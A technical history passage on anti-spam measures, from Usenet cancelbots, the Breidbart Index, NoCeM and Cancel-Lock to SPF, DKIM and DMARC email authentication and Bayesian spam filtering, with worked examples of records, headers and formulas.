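An anonymous volunteer known as Cancelmoose began cancelling spam regularly in mid-1994. Handler (1995), in *San Francisco Editorial*, reported that Cancelmoose sent the cancels through the news server of the Norwegian university where Gulbrandsen worked, and received comments through an anonymous mail service in Finland. In December 1994 Michael Wolff advertised his book *Net Chat* in 150 newsgroups, and a few days later Cancelmoose cancelled every copy. Cancelmoose announced such cancels in the newsgroups where administrators discussed abuse, and replied to critics. In a straw poll in three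 of those groups that month, as many as 90 percent of readers thought cancels for this kind of posting were justified. Those readers had chosen to follow discussions of abuse, so they were probably more likely to approve than other users.

Handler was drafting a proposal to allow only an article's author, or the administrator of the server where it was posted, to cancel it. He saw that this would also stop Cancelmoose and the other volunteers, whom he approved of. Usenet could not restrict cancelling in this way without losing its defence against spam.

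### Counting copies

The volunteers needed a definition of spam that strangers would accept. *Current Spam thresholds and guidelines* (Lewis, 1998) describes the one that most of them had adopted. Chris Lewis had become the best-known canceller by accident. In December 1994 somebody cancelled every message in two newsgroups and then flooded them with thousands of new ones. After cleaning up, Lewis found that he had a working cancelbot.

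The definition uses a score invented by Seth Breidbart, the Breidbart Index (BI). If somebody posts *k* copies of an article, and copy *i* goes to *nᵢ* newsgroups, then

BI = √n₁ + √n₂ + … + √nₖ

Volunteers could cancel the copies once the BI reached 20 within 45 days. Because of the square root, crossposting, in which a single article names several newsgroups in its header, raises the BI less than posting separate copies. A server stores a crossposted article only once but has to store every separate copy. The table shows four ways to make an article appear in 36 newsgroups.

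| What the sender posts | Calculation | BI | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy, crossposted to 36 newsgroups | 1 × √36 | 6 | No |
| 4 copies, each crossposted to 9 | 4 × √9 | 12 | No |
| 9 copies, each crossposted to 4 | 9 × √4 | 18 | No |
| 36 separate copies | 36 × √1 | 36 | Yes |

A single article would have to go to 400 newsgroups to reach 20, which the software did not allow. Some people thought the index was too lenient towards crossposting. An experimental version, the BI2, averages the BI with the total number of newsgroups. Under the BI2, the four copies to nine newsgroups each would score (12 + 36) / 2 = 24, which is above 20.

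The 45-day window moved forward each day, so a spammer could not reset the count by waiting for a new month. Volunteers could keep cancelling new copies while the total for the previous 45 days stayed above the threshold, unless the spammer publicly promised to stop. One chain letter, "Make Money Fast", had exceeded the threshold for so long that anyone could cancel copies on sight.

Lewis insisted that volunteers cancelled spam for "_how many times_ it was said and not _what_ was said". The same limit applied to advertisements and appeals for good causes. In 1995 Lewis cancelled mass postings by Austin Bastable, a campaigner for voluntary euthanasia who had multiple sclerosis. Lewis sympathised with the campaign but said that "spam is spam".

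Usenet's users could never have agreed on which opinions to delete, but most could accept a numerical limit that ignored content. Ignoring content also gave the volunteers an answer to the charge of censorship. Skirvin compares a spam cancel to stopping somebody from shouting through a megaphone in the middle of the night. He adds that the best guess was that American law allowed third-party cancels only if they ignored content, though no court had tested this.

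Under this threshold, much unwanted material stayed up. Robert Braver, another canceller, said he often had to leave messages alone because they fell below it, even when they were off-topic in every newsgroup they went to. Cancelmoose had refused to set a fixed number, expecting people to post one copy fewer than the limit.

The volunteers also could not ignore content completely, because they had to decide whether two articles were "substantively identical". Lewis's definition included differently worded articles that advertised the same service, so somebody had to read the articles, or write a program to compare them, before counting them.

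### How volunteers made themselves accountable

The cancellers also agreed on how to label their cancels. Skirvin describes three conventions:

- An X-Cancelled-By line gave an email address for the canceller, who was supposed to answer complaints sent there.
- The cancel's own message identifier was the original's with "cancel." in front. If two volunteers cancelled the same article, their cancels had the same identifier, and servers refused the second as a repeat.
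- The Path contained the name of a machine that did not exist, such as "cyberspam" for spam cancels. People called this a pseudosite. An operator who did not want spam cancels could give "cyberspam" as another name for his or her own server, and the software would then treat those cancels as articles the server had already handled.

Posters had used the same trick with the Path to hide articles from particular sites. Responsible cancellers also posted a notice of what they had done, with a sample of the spam, and told the poster and the poster's administrator.

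Skirvin reprints a cancel that Lewis sent on 8 June 1997 for an advertisement in a newsgroup for recovering alcoholics. Lewis falsely gave the spammer's address in the Sender line so servers could act on the cancel, but gave his own in the From and X-Cancelled-By lines so readers could see who had sent it. A note underneath reports 1,041 copies from that user, 503 of them that day, and lists addresses for complaints to the provider.

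These labels helped honest volunteers show what they were doing, but a vandal could leave them out or put somebody else's name in them.

### When cancelling went wrong

The best-known accident happened a year before the Green Card advertisement. Richard Depew, a microbiology professor in Ohio, objected to anonymous postings and wrote a cancelbot called ARMM (Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation) to remove them. On the night of 30 March 1993, according to the Jargon File's *ARMM*, the program misidentified its own control messages as anonymous postings. It responded to each with another message, which it also misidentified, and added text to the header every time. More than 200 messages went to the newsgroup news.admin.policy, with headers that grew to several screens. The messages crashed at least one mail system and annoyed people who paid by the minute for their Usenet feed.

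Goldman writes that ARMM had cancelled just one anonymous posting before it went wrong. Depew later became an accepted canceller of binary files, such as pictures and programs, posted to newsgroups meant for text. Skirvin thinks it was worse when somebody's misconfigured cancelbot cancelled everything from netcom.com, a large provider. He advises anyone writing a cancelbot to ask whether they could operate it while drunk.

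Other people used cancels to silence their opponents. From late 1994, messages critical of the Church of Scientology began to disappear from the newsgroup alt.religion.scientology. Some cancels included the excuse that the messages contained trade secrets, meaning the church's unpublished scriptures. Critics called the unknown sender the CancelBunny and blamed the church. Skirvin thinks the evidence supports the critics, but Goldman reports the church's involvement only as their belief. Users traced several CancelBunnies, who lost their accounts, but others replaced them. One reader wrote a program called Lazarus that posted a notice in the newsgroup whenever a cancel arrived for one of its messages. The cancels drew attention to the dispute, and the newsgroup became one of the busier ones on Usenet.

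In September 1996 unknown attackers sent tens of thousands of cancels across many newsgroups. They invented new pseudosites, such as "geekcancel" for computing newsgroups and an anti-Jewish slur for soc.culture.israel, so operators who had opted out of "cyberspam" were not protected. The cancels stopped after a few days, and Lewis reposted almost everything they had removed, but similar attacks followed. One of them led UUNET to close a news server that had accepted articles from anybody.

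A canceller could also keep to the agreed purpose and still be a problem. By 1999 a cancelbot called Cosmo Roadkill had issued more cancels than any other and was removing most of Usenet's spam. The program made mistakes, but its operator, known only as Uncle Roadkill, never answered complaints. Skirvin offered no solution, remarking only that "at least people are outraged". Each server operator could refuse the program's cancels, but would then get more spam. Other volunteers had no control over Uncle Roadkill either. When about forty of them stopped cancelling in the strike of April 1998, Cosmo Roadkill kept issuing cancels.

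### The case against cancelling other people's words

Some people thought nobody should cancel another person's article, however many copies had been posted. Vulis called the cancellers "self-appointed judges" who impersonated other posters and claimed a consensus that did not exist. He had a point about the consensus, because the volunteers had formed it mainly in newsgroups about abuse, which most users never read.

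Opting out, the usual answer, did not fully shield a site from cancels. Vulis's site ignored all cancels, but the sites that supplied it with articles honoured them, so a cancel that reached a supplier before it had passed on an article could keep that article from Vulis's readers. The volunteers also complained about this effect. In their 1998 strike statement, as reported by Internet News, they accused a growing number of sites of turning off cancels while "implicitly relying on the spam cancelers" to remove spam before it arrived.

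Goldman was more worried about personal attacks. If Tom dislikes Harry, Tom can run a cancelbot that removes everything Harry posts. The First Amendment protects free speech only from the government, and Harry might have no other legal remedy, especially if Tom is anonymous or lives abroad. Shortly before the attacks of September 1996, Goldman wrote that it was "a little surprising" that people had not abused cancels more.

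The opponents also had a slogan, "if one may cancel, all may cancel". An anonymous programmer called HipCrime used it to justify releasing NewsAgent, a program that let anyone send cancels in bulk. The slogan correctly describes how cancels worked, because a server could not tell Lewis's cancels from forgeries in Lewis's name. But it is a poor defence of NewsAgent, because HipCrime first used the program on moderated newsgroups and on discussions that HipCrime disliked.

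In July 1998, a dispute arose over whether newsgroups could opt out of cancellation. Some users had recreated a family of newsgroups called free.* on the principle that nobody would cancel anything there. Several cancellers were outraged that anyone would tell them what to do without consulting them. Others replied that if the cancellers ignored the wishes of the newsgroups' users, they were no better than the rogues. The argument died down without settling whether users had to request an exemption for their newsgroups or cancellers had to ask for permission.

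The volunteers' best argument was that spam would have killed Usenet long before without cancels. The 1998 strike came closest to testing this. During its two weeks, some servers and small providers without spam filters crashed, but Usenet did not collapse. Cosmo Roadkill's cancels make the result hard to interpret. Still, by then newer server software could refuse excessive copies automatically, and Vulis's objections don't apply to a filter that operators run on their own machines. The case for third-party cancels was stronger in 1994, when few servers had such filters.

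### Putting cancelled articles back

Kevin Lipsitz, a spammer, cancelled messages that complained about him in a newsgroup on network abuse. Lewis responded with a program called Dave the Resurrector, which watched for cancels in the same family of newsgroups and reposted the articles. Dave could not check whether a cancel was genuine, as Skirvin explains, so it reposted nearly every cancelled article except those that an accepted spam canceller had removed. It normally ignored articles more than four days old and stopped after 30 reposts in a run, but Lewis could lift these limits during an attack.

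Reposting kept the discussion of abuse going, but authors could no longer easily withdraw articles they regretted posting there. Each repost needed a new message identifier, or servers would have rejected it as a duplicate, and changing the identifier broke some digital signatures. The program suited a few newsgroups under regular attack, but using it across the whole network would have doubled the traffic, with one article to delete each message and another to restore it.

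### NoCeM: advice instead of commands

Cancelmoose gave up cancelling and developed NoCeM, pronounced "no see 'em", to replace third-party cancels. A NoCeM notice lists articles that its author thinks nobody will want to read, and the author signs it with Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a public-key encryption program. Server administrators and individual readers choose whose notices to trust and what to do with the listed articles. They can delete the articles, hide them or ignore the advice, and Skirvin mentions that a reader could even use the list to read those articles first.

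NoCeM answers most objections to cancels. Cancellers sign notices as themselves, so they do not have to impersonate the poster. A vandal can sign notices too, but they affect only those who have chosen to trust that vandal. The signature authenticates the canceller, and each operator or reader decides whether to authorise that canceller's notices. Readers on the same server can choose differently, which cancels do not allow.

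Falk and Southwick greeted NoCeM as the end of both spam and cancelling, but few people adopted it. In 1998 most newsreaders that supported it ran only on Unix, and restrictions on the import and export of encryption made PGP's legal status uncertain outside the United States. In 1999 Skirvin reported that fewer sites honoured NoCeM notices than cancels. Cancels worked by default, whereas an operator had to install NoCeM and choose whom to trust. NoCeM notices were themselves Usenet articles, so they could be cancelled too, and attackers used forged cancels against the newsgroup that distributed them.

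### Signed messages for creating and removing newsgroups

PGP was more successful for the control messages that create and remove newsgroups, where unofficial signatures became common. HipCrime's later programs had used such messages to create thousands of bogus newsgroups on unattended servers. *Cancel-Locks in Netnews Articles* (Bäuerle, 2018), the Cancel-Lock standard, recommends signatures for these messages because everybody should be able to verify who sent them.

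This is probably partly because few people need to sign. A family of newsgroups generally has one maintainer, so an operator can install that person's public key once and configure the server to accept it for those newsgroups only. The server can then use the key to check both who sent a message and whether that person had the authority to send it. Cancels are harder because any user may want to withdraw an article, and no operator can keep a public key for every user.

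### Cancel-Lock

Cancel-Lock lets a server check a cancel without knowing who the author is. The server checks only that the sender knows a secret the author had when posting the article. Vulis described a version in 1995 and credited the idea to two other Usenet users. The scheme requires a hash function, which turns any text into a short string. The string is easy to compute, but recovering the text from it is practically impossible. Export restrictions applied to PGP but not to hash functions.

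In the version that became an internet standard in 2018, the process goes as follows:

1. Ann's newsreader holds a long random secret, *sec*, that it never publishes. When she writes an article, the newsreader gives it a message identifier, *mid*.
2. The newsreader combines the two in a keyed hash (HMAC) to produce a key for this article alone: K = HMAC(sec, mid).
3. It hashes the key again and puts the result, hash(K), in a Cancel-Lock line in the article's header. Everyone can see this lock, but nobody can work out K from it.
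4. To withdraw the article, Ann's newsreader calculates K again from *sec* and *mid*, so it does not need to keep a list of old keys. It sends a cancel with K in a Cancel-Key line.
5. A server that receives the cancel hashes K and compares the result with the lock on the original article. If they match, the request has passed the check. If they differ, or if either line is missing, it has failed.

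Bäuerle gives an example with the identifier `<12345@mid.example>` and the secret "ExampleSecret". The article's lock begins `s/pmK/3g` and its key begins `qv1VXHYi`. A forger who sees the lock would have to find a text whose hash matches it, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. Once Ann sends the cancel, everyone can read the key, but it fits only that article and does not reveal *sec*. If somebody steals *sec*, they can cancel every article she has locked with it.

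An article can have more than one lock, and a key to any of them is enough to cancel it. A moderator, or the server where the article enters the network, can add a lock before the article spreads, so a provider can still remove its own users' spam. If the provider can authenticate its users, it can also lock and unlock articles for those with old newsreaders. The locks do not identify the author, so someone can post anonymously and still be the only person able to withdraw the article.

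Cancel-Lock does not protect the rest of the message. A forger who receives Ann's cancel early can copy the key into a fake replacement for her article, and servers that receive the fake before her cancel should accept it. Bäuerle considers this a small loss, since anyone can already post a new article in Ann's name. A bigger limitation is that a volunteer like Lewis has no key to a spammer's article, so a server that obeys only cancels with matching keys will refuse the spam cancels along with the forged ones, as Handler had expected of any such scheme.

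In *How to authenticate cancel messages today*, Templeton wanted to keep both kinds of cancel, with locks for authors and signed certificates for trusted third parties. Expecting ordinary upgrades to take years, Templeton proposed a shortcut. A few dozen of the busiest servers would relabel unauthenticated cancels as "oldcancel", a command that older servers would ignore. Two or three trusted sites would then email each author for confirmation and send out a signed cancel in place of the old one. At about 1,000 cancels a day from authors, the work seemed manageable. But the plan gave those sites the power to authorise deletions across the network, the kind of power people had objected to in the cancellers. The 2018 standard contains only the locks and keys, and leaves signatures to separate systems.

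Cancel-Lock was adopted slowly. Simon Lyall had written a draft standard for it in November 1998, and the following year Skirvin found no method of authenticating cancels in wide use. The final standard came almost twenty years after Lyall's draft. By then some software supported the locks, but Bäuerle wrote that newsreaders were "moving forward extremely slowly" and that many people still used ones from before 2000. An author could benefit before everyone else upgraded. Vulis had suggested that servers insist on a key only when the original article had a lock, so that old articles and old newsreaders would keep working. Articles without locks remained as easy to cancel as in 1994 on any server that still honoured cancels.

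## Proving which domain sent a message: SPF, DKIM and DMARC

With Cancel-Lock, a server can check that a cancel comes from an article's author without learning who the author is. Email operators, however, needed to know who had sent a message so they could decide how to treat that sender's next one.

Suppose a forger sends thousands of messages in the name of a bank. If an operator blocks the bank's name, the bank and its customers suffer, while the forger moves on to another name. If the operator instead trusts the bank because of its good record, the forgeries get in. Complaints go to the bank, which cannot stop the messages. Blocking, reputation and blame all work badly when senders can use each other's names, so one view is that operators have to verify the name first, even if a proven name does not itself stop spam.

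Blocklists had partly avoided the problem by using the connecting machine's address instead, but a firm's machines usually get new addresses when it changes provider. A domain is a registered name, such as the part of an email address after the @ sign. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, argues that domains are more stable than machine addresses, so their reputations are likely to be more accurate.

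### Why the domain and not the person

People could already sign their own mail with PGP or S/MIME (Secure/Multipurpose Internet Mail Extensions). PGP users make their own keys and vouch for each other's keys by signing them. If Ben trusts Carla's judgement and Carla has signed Ann's key, Ben can accept Ann's key without meeting her. PGP users call this network of vouching the web of trust. S/MIME relies instead on certificates from certificate authorities.

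A signature shows only that whoever made it had a particular key. Debian's page on forgeries points out that this could be one person, a group, or anyone else who has learned the secret. Ben still has to find out whose key it is, the same problem Usenet's designers could not solve in 1979. The web of trust helps only if a chain of acquaintances connects Ben to the sender, and S/MIME requires each sender to get a certificate. Early users also gained little, because Ben could not treat unsigned mail as suspicious while nearly everyone he knew sent it.

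S/MIME spread in some places, such as government, but not across the internet as a whole. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) explains why DMARC's designers left it out. S/MIME authenticates users rather than domains, and the work of distributing keys is often enough to rule it out. Herr and Levine add that people have long promised to make key distribution easier, without result, and that experiments indicated S/MIME would not have made DMARC much more accurate.

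A domain is easier to authenticate than an individual sender. One administrator can set up the checks for a whole firm without its staff having to do anything. The keys can be published in the existing DNS, where normally only a domain's owner can add records under its name. Anyone who finds a key there therefore knows which domain it belongs to without asking a certificate authority.

However, nobody outside the firm can verify which of its users sent a message. If Ann's colleague sends a message in Ann's name through the firm's server, it passes the check. Kitterman leaves it to mail services to restrict users to their own addresses, and mentions PGP and S/MIME as other ways to verify a person. The recipient's operator therefore learns which domain to hold responsible and relies on that domain to control its users, much as FidoNet relied on its operators to control theirs.

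### SPF: a list of permitted machines

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the machines that may send its mail. Wong and Schlitt (2006) published it as an experimental specification, which Kitterman's version later replaced. Kitterman traces the idea of checking an email address against a DNS record partly to Paul Vixie, who had helped start the Real-time Blackhole List. SPF works rather like a blocklist in reverse, because the domain's owner lists the machines to accept.

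An imaginary North Bank might publish this record:

`northbank.example. TXT "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 include:mailer.example -all"`

When a machine tries to deliver a message to a university, the university's server does the following:

1. It takes the domain from the return address on the envelope, here northbank.example, and notes the address of the connecting machine.
2. It looks up the domain's SPF record in the DNS.
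3. It compares the machine with each term in the record, from left to right, and stops at the first match. The `ip4` term matches the bank's own mail server. The `include` term matches any machine that would pass under the record of mailer.example, a contractor that sends the bank's newsletters.
4. If neither term matches, `-all` does, because it matches every machine. The minus sign makes the result a fail.

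An owner who is less sure of the list can write `~all` to say that other machines are probably not authorised, or `?all` to say nothing about them. The owner of a domain that never sends mail can publish `v=spf1 -all`, so that every message with that domain in its return address fails the SPF check.

An SPF record may contain at most ten terms that require further DNS lookups. Without this limit, an attacker could publish a record full of references to a victim's domain, send mail to many servers, and have them all flood the victim with queries. An honest firm that uses many contractors can also exceed the limit, and the check then ends in an error.

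The server can do all this before it receives the text of the message, which saves work. But Herr and Levine warn that refusing mail at this point may lose messages that would have passed a later signature check.

SPF's reliability depends on the list of sending addresses that a domain's owner publishes. According to Herr and Levine, receivers were lax about enforcing SPF, and many owners published records that covered very large ranges of IP addresses. Anyone who can send from one of those addresses can pass. SPF can also fail legitimate forwarded mail, because the forwarder's machine is not on the list. Most importantly, SPF checks the return address, not the From field that people read.

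### DKIM: a signature from the domain

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) puts a signature in the message's header. Allman, Callas and colleagues (2007), who worked at Sendmail, PGP Corporation, Yahoo and Cisco, wrote the first standard. Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, replaced it. A signature from North Bank might look like this, with the long strings shortened:

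```
DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; c=relaxed/relaxed;
  d=northbank.example; s=march2026;
  h=from:to:subject:date;
  bh=MTIzNDU2Nzg5...; b=dzdVyOfAKCdL...
```

The `d` tag names the domain that takes responsibility for the message, and `h` lists the header fields that the signature covers. To make the signature, the bank's server first hashes the body, which gives `bh`. It then hashes the listed header fields together with the DKIM-Signature field itself, leaving `b` empty, and signs the result with the bank's secret key:

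bh = H(body)

b = Sign(secret key, H(listed header fields, DKIM-Signature field without b))

The second hash includes `bh`, so the signature covers the body as well as the header. The university's server looks up the public key at `march2026._domainkey.northbank.example`, a name it builds from the `s` and `d` tags. It then recalculates both hashes and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the amount in the body or the address in the From field, the check fails.

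Mail systems sometimes make harmless changes in transit, such as breaking a long header line in a different place. The signer can therefore choose "relaxed" processing, shown in the `c` tag, which ignores most spacing differences before hashing. Under the stricter "simple" setting, almost any change breaks the signature. A signer can also list a header field that the message does not contain, so that the signature fails if somebody adds that field later.

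The `s` tag, called the selector, lets a domain have several keys at once. The bank can give its contractor a separate key and withdraw it when the contract ends. To replace its own key, the bank can publish a new one under a new selector and leave the old one in place until mail already sent has arrived.

Crocker and colleagues designed DKIM so that operators could adopt it one at a time. It needs no certificate authorities or new service for distributing keys. The signature is in the header, so it does not confuse readers whose mail programs don't support DKIM. The recipient's server does not have to reject a message because its signature is bad. Crocker and colleagues call DKIM's security goals modest compared with those of other signature systems. DKIM depends on the security of the DNS, since an attacker who can forge DNS answers can supply a false key.

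Crocker and colleagues also allow the signing domain to differ from the domain in the From field, so that a relay or a mailing list can sign. A forger can therefore write the bank's address in the From field and add a valid signature from his own domain.

### DMARC: matching the proof to the From field

SPF and DKIM each prove something about a domain, but not necessarily the one the reader sees. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) adds the missing comparison. If the domain in the From field has a DMARC record, the message passes when at least one of these is true:

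- SPF passes, and the domain in the return address matches the domain in the From field.
- A DKIM signature is valid, and its `d` domain matches the domain in the From field.

Herr and Levine call this match "alignment". Strict alignment requires the two domains to be identical. Relaxed alignment, which nearly all owners use, requires only that they belong to the same organisation, so foo.example.com matches news.example.com but not foo.example.net. Relaxed alignment is risky for organisations that let others run parts of their domain, because somebody who controls the DNS records of evil.example.com can publish an SPF record there and send mail that passes as foo@example.com.

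DMARC's designers chose the From field because people use it to see who wrote to them, and because it is the only sender field that every message must have. They also considered the Sender field, which a mailing list can use to show that it relayed a message. But mail programs do not display that field consistently, so a forger could have passed the check with a name the reader never saw.

The owner publishes the DMARC record in the DNS:

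`_dmarc.northbank.example. TXT "v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@northbank.example"`

The domain owner uses the `p` tag to indicate how it regards messages that fail: `none` expresses no preference, `quarantine` marks them as suspicious, and `reject` marks them as a clear misuse of the domain. This fills a gap left by DKIM, which can't show whether an unsigned message in the bank's name is a forgery or the bank just doesn't sign its mail. Publishing `p=reject` indicates that the bank expects all its mail to pass.

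The `rua` tag gives an address for reports, which participating receivers should send at least once a day. The reports show which machines have sent mail in the domain's name. Some belong to forgers, but others may belong to the domain owner's contractors or be servers the owner has forgotten. Herr and Levine therefore advise owners to start with `p=none` and correct their own faults, which may take many months, before asking receivers to quarantine or reject mail.

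A DMARC record does not bind the recipient's operator, who may accept a message that fails or refuse one that passes. Herr and Levine say receivers must not reject a failing message solely because the domain owner has published `p=reject`, since legitimate mail can fail after passing through a mailing list. A receiver with no other information must treat the message as if the policy were `quarantine`.

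### What changed in 2026

A group of companies that included AOL, Bank of America, Google, Microsoft, PayPal and Yahoo wrote DMARC outside the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most of the internet's technical standards. It appeared in March 2015 as RFC 7489, an informational document. Herr and Levine's version, RFC 9989, replaced it in May 2026. An IETF group produced the new version, which is a Proposed Standard and so puts DMARC on the standards track. Records still begin with `v=DMARC1`, so most existing ones should continue to work.

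The largest technical change is in how servers work out which domains belong to the same organisation. The names shop.example.com and mail.example.com probably have one owner, but two names ending in .co.uk usually do not. Servers used to consult a list of endings, such as .com and .co.uk, under which independent organisations register names. The 2015 document did not require a particular list or say how often to update it, so two servers could get different results.

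The new method, called a tree walk, uses the DNS itself. For a.mail.example.com, the server looks for DMARC records at that name, then at mail.example.com, example.com and com. It normally treats the shortest name with a record as the organisation's domain. The operator of an ending such as .co.uk can mark its own record so that servers treat each name directly below that ending as a separate organisation. The walk stops after eight queries so that an attacker can't force hundreds of lookups by sending mail from a name with hundreds of parts. Servers that still use the old list may choose a different organisational domain from those that use the tree walk.

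The new version also removed the `pct` tag, which let an owner ask receivers to apply a policy to only a percentage of failing messages. Receivers applied it accurately only at 0 and 100. Some mail systems treated 0 as a signal to rewrite the From field of messages they passed on. Owners found this useful for testing, so the new version keeps this option as a yes-or-no test tag, `t`. A new `np` tag lets the bank set a policy for subdomains that do not exist, such as refunds.northbank.example, which a forger might invent.

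The working group also discussed dropping SPF from DMARC because broad SPF records let the wrong senders pass. Members could not agree, so SPF remains, but a domain owner who publishes `p=reject` must also sign messages with DKIM.

### Three messages from "North Bank"

Ben, at the university, receives three messages that seem to come from his bank, North Bank. The bank has published the SPF and DMARC records shown above, along with its DKIM key. The university's server records the results of its checks in an Authentication-Results field that it adds to each message. A forger could add such a field too, so Ben's mail program should rely only on the one from the university's server.

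The first message is honest:

```
Return-Path: <bounces@northbank.example>
Authentication-Results: mx.university.example;
  spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=northbank.example;
  dkim=pass header.d=northbank.example;
  dmarc=pass header.from=northbank.example
From: North Bank <service@northbank.example>
Subject: Your March statement
```

All three domains are the same. DMARC needs only one match, so the message would still pass if either SPF or DKIM failed.

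The second message comes from a forger who owns parcel-offers.example and has set up SPF and DKIM for it:

```
Return-Path: <info@parcel-offers.example>
Authentication-Results: mx.university.example;
  spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=parcel-offers.example;
  dkim=pass header.d=parcel-offers.example;
  dmarc=fail header.from=northbank.example
From: North Bank <service@northbank.example>
Subject: Your account is locked
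```

To Ben, the From field looks the same as in the genuine message. SPF and DKIM both correctly pass, because the forger controls parcel-offers.example. DMARC fails because neither result matches northbank.example. Without DMARC, the server would have had no failed check. The university's server finds `p=reject` in the bank's record. If it has no other evidence of abuse, it treats the message as suspicious and keeps it out of Ben's inbox. If it has other evidence, such as earlier spam from parcel-offers.example, it can refuse the message.

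For the third message, the forger has registered n0rthbank.example, with a zero in place of the letter o, and published all three kinds of record for it:

```
Return-Path: <bounces@n0rthbank.example>
Authentication-Results: mx.university.example;
  spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=n0rthbank.example;
  dkim=pass header.d=n0rthbank.example;
  dmarc=pass header.from=n0rthbank.example
From: North Bank <service@n0rthbank.example>
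Subject: Your account is locked
```

Every check correctly passes, because the message does come from n0rthbank.example. The forger may not need a similar domain. The words "North Bank" before the address are a display name, which the sender can choose freely, and some mail programs show little else. The forger could write `North Bank <info@parcel-offers.example>` and also pass. Herr and Levine describe false display names as an increasingly common attack. DMARC protects only the exact domain, so it covers neither false display names nor lookalike domains.

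### What a pass means

When a message passes DMARC, the recipient's operator learns that the owner of the domain in the From field authorised its use. Herr and Levine write that this carries no "explicit or implicit value assertion" about the message or the owner. The owner may be a swindler, and the message may be false or unwanted. DMARC does not check the part of the address before the @ sign or examine the content. Even mail from an honest domain can be harmful, as in Kitterman's example of a virus that spreads from within a trusted source. If an intruder takes over Ann's mailbox and writes to Ben through her firm's server, the message should pass every check.

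A failed check does not prove forgery either, because the firm may have forgotten to list a server or a relay may have changed the message. Herr and Levine say that messages that fail should not count against a domain's reputation, because its owner may have had nothing to do with them.

In these standards, "authorised" means only that a domain's owner allows a machine to use its name. The standards don't cover whether anyone should act on the message. If a message from a supplier's domain passes DMARC and asks Ann's firm to pay future invoices into a new account, the firm still has to decide whether that message is enough to change the account.

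DMARC therefore does more to protect domains with good reputations than to expose those with bad ones. North Bank can build a reputation over years, and forgers can no longer easily use or damage it. A spammer has no reason to keep a domain once it has a bad record. Kitterman notes that spammers can pass SPF with disposable domains, and they can do the same with DKIM and DMARC. When a domain registered that morning passes, the recipient's operator knows which domain's record to check, but that domain doesn't have one yet.

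## Making spam unprofitable, whoever sends it

A spammer who can register a new domain every morning has little to fear from authentication, but still has to make money. On one view, defenders should therefore attack the spammer's profits and worry less about identity. Most spam is a business, and its profit can be written as

profit per message = response rate × value of a response − cost of sending

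If the result is below zero, a spammer motivated by money will stop, and nobody has to identify him. When operators shunned UUNET and McColo, spammers moved to other providers, but a spammer who loses money on every message has no reason to move, because he would lose money elsewhere too.

Spam can survive on a tiny response rate because sending it costs so little. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) puts the cost of a paper mailing to a million people at $250,000 or more. Such a mailing might bring in 21,500 responses, at a cost of about $12 each. For email, *A Plan for Spam*, by the programmer Paul Graham (2002), gives a price of about $200 per million messages and a response rate of at most 15 per million. At those figures, a spammer breaks even if each response is worth about $13. Most of the burden falls on the recipients. If a million people each spend a second deleting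 a message, they lose nearly 280 hours between them.

### Filtering by content

Graham argued that spammers could get round every other barrier but still had to deliver a sales pitch. He first spent six months writing rules to recognise these pitches. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7 percent of his spam, along with 1.2 percent of his legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages. He thought most users would find having a legitimate message blocked about ten times worse than receiving spam.

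He then let a program work out the rules from examples:

1. The program takes about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and counts how often each word occurs in each collection. It includes the words in the headers.
2. It gives each word a probability *p* that a message containing it is spam. If the word occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* legitimate ones, then p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G). Graham doubled *g* to make the filter less likely to block legitimate mail. He kept *p* between 0.01 and 0.99, and gave new words 0.4.
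3. When a message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5.
4. It combines them into one probability for the whole message:

P = p₁p₂…pₙ / [p₁p₂…pₙ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)]

5. If P is above 0.9, it treats the message as spam.

Suppose a short message contains only three words that the filter knows, "unsecured" at 0.9, "offer" at 0.8 and "meeting" at 0.3. The product of the probabilities is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216, and the product of their complements is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.014. P is therefore 0.216 / 0.230, or about 0.94, and the message goes to the spam folder. If it also contained a word at 0.05, P would fall to about 0.45 and the filter would let it through. Graham programmed in the language Lisp, and no spam he had received mentioned it, so a message containing the word "Lisp" was much more likely to reach him.

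The method is called Bayesian because it combines evidence using Bayes' rule. It treats each word as independent evidence, although words such as "special" and "offers" often occur together. Graham reported that the filter still missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail, but he had trained it on his own mail, and his vocabulary was unusual. He wanted each user to train a separate filter with a "delete-as-spam" button, partly so that spammers could not practise against a single filter until they beat it.

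In the formula, a filter lowers the response rate. If filters stop 95 percent of spam, reaching the same number of readers costs twenty times as much, and Graham's spammer needs about $267 per response instead of $13. Graham expected few businesses to have margins that large, and hoped spammers would eventually give up.

A spammer whose costs are low enough can also respond to filters by sending more spam. According to Kanich and colleagues, content filters pushed spammers to increase their volume, and by 2008 spammers were sending an estimated 120 billion or more messages a day. Filters could therefore reduce the spam that readers saw while leaving operators with more traffic to process.

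### Disguises and shared filters

Graham had expected spammers to misspell suspicious words, but a Bayesian filter soon learns the misspellings, which almost never occur in legitimate mail. He thought spammers would end up sending bland notes with a link, which would sell less. Spammers also learned to make every copy different. The Storm botnet, which Kanich and colleagues studied, gave its infected computers a template and lists of words, from which each assembled a new message for each recipient. Other spammers put their text into pictures, and researchers responded with filters that examined images (Ferrara, 2019, *The History of Digital Spam*).

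Large mail services gained an advantage by pooling their users' reports. If the first few recipients mark a message as spam, the service can move similar messages out of everyone else's inbox. Services also began to score senders. Debin Liu's *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007) describes systems that averaged past reports about a machine, a domain or a single address, and some that also looked at who normally wrote to whom. The security company CipherTrust found that about 30 percent of mail came from machines it had not seen before and that more than 95 percent of this mail was malicious, so a machine's lack of a record was itself evidence that its mail was malicious.

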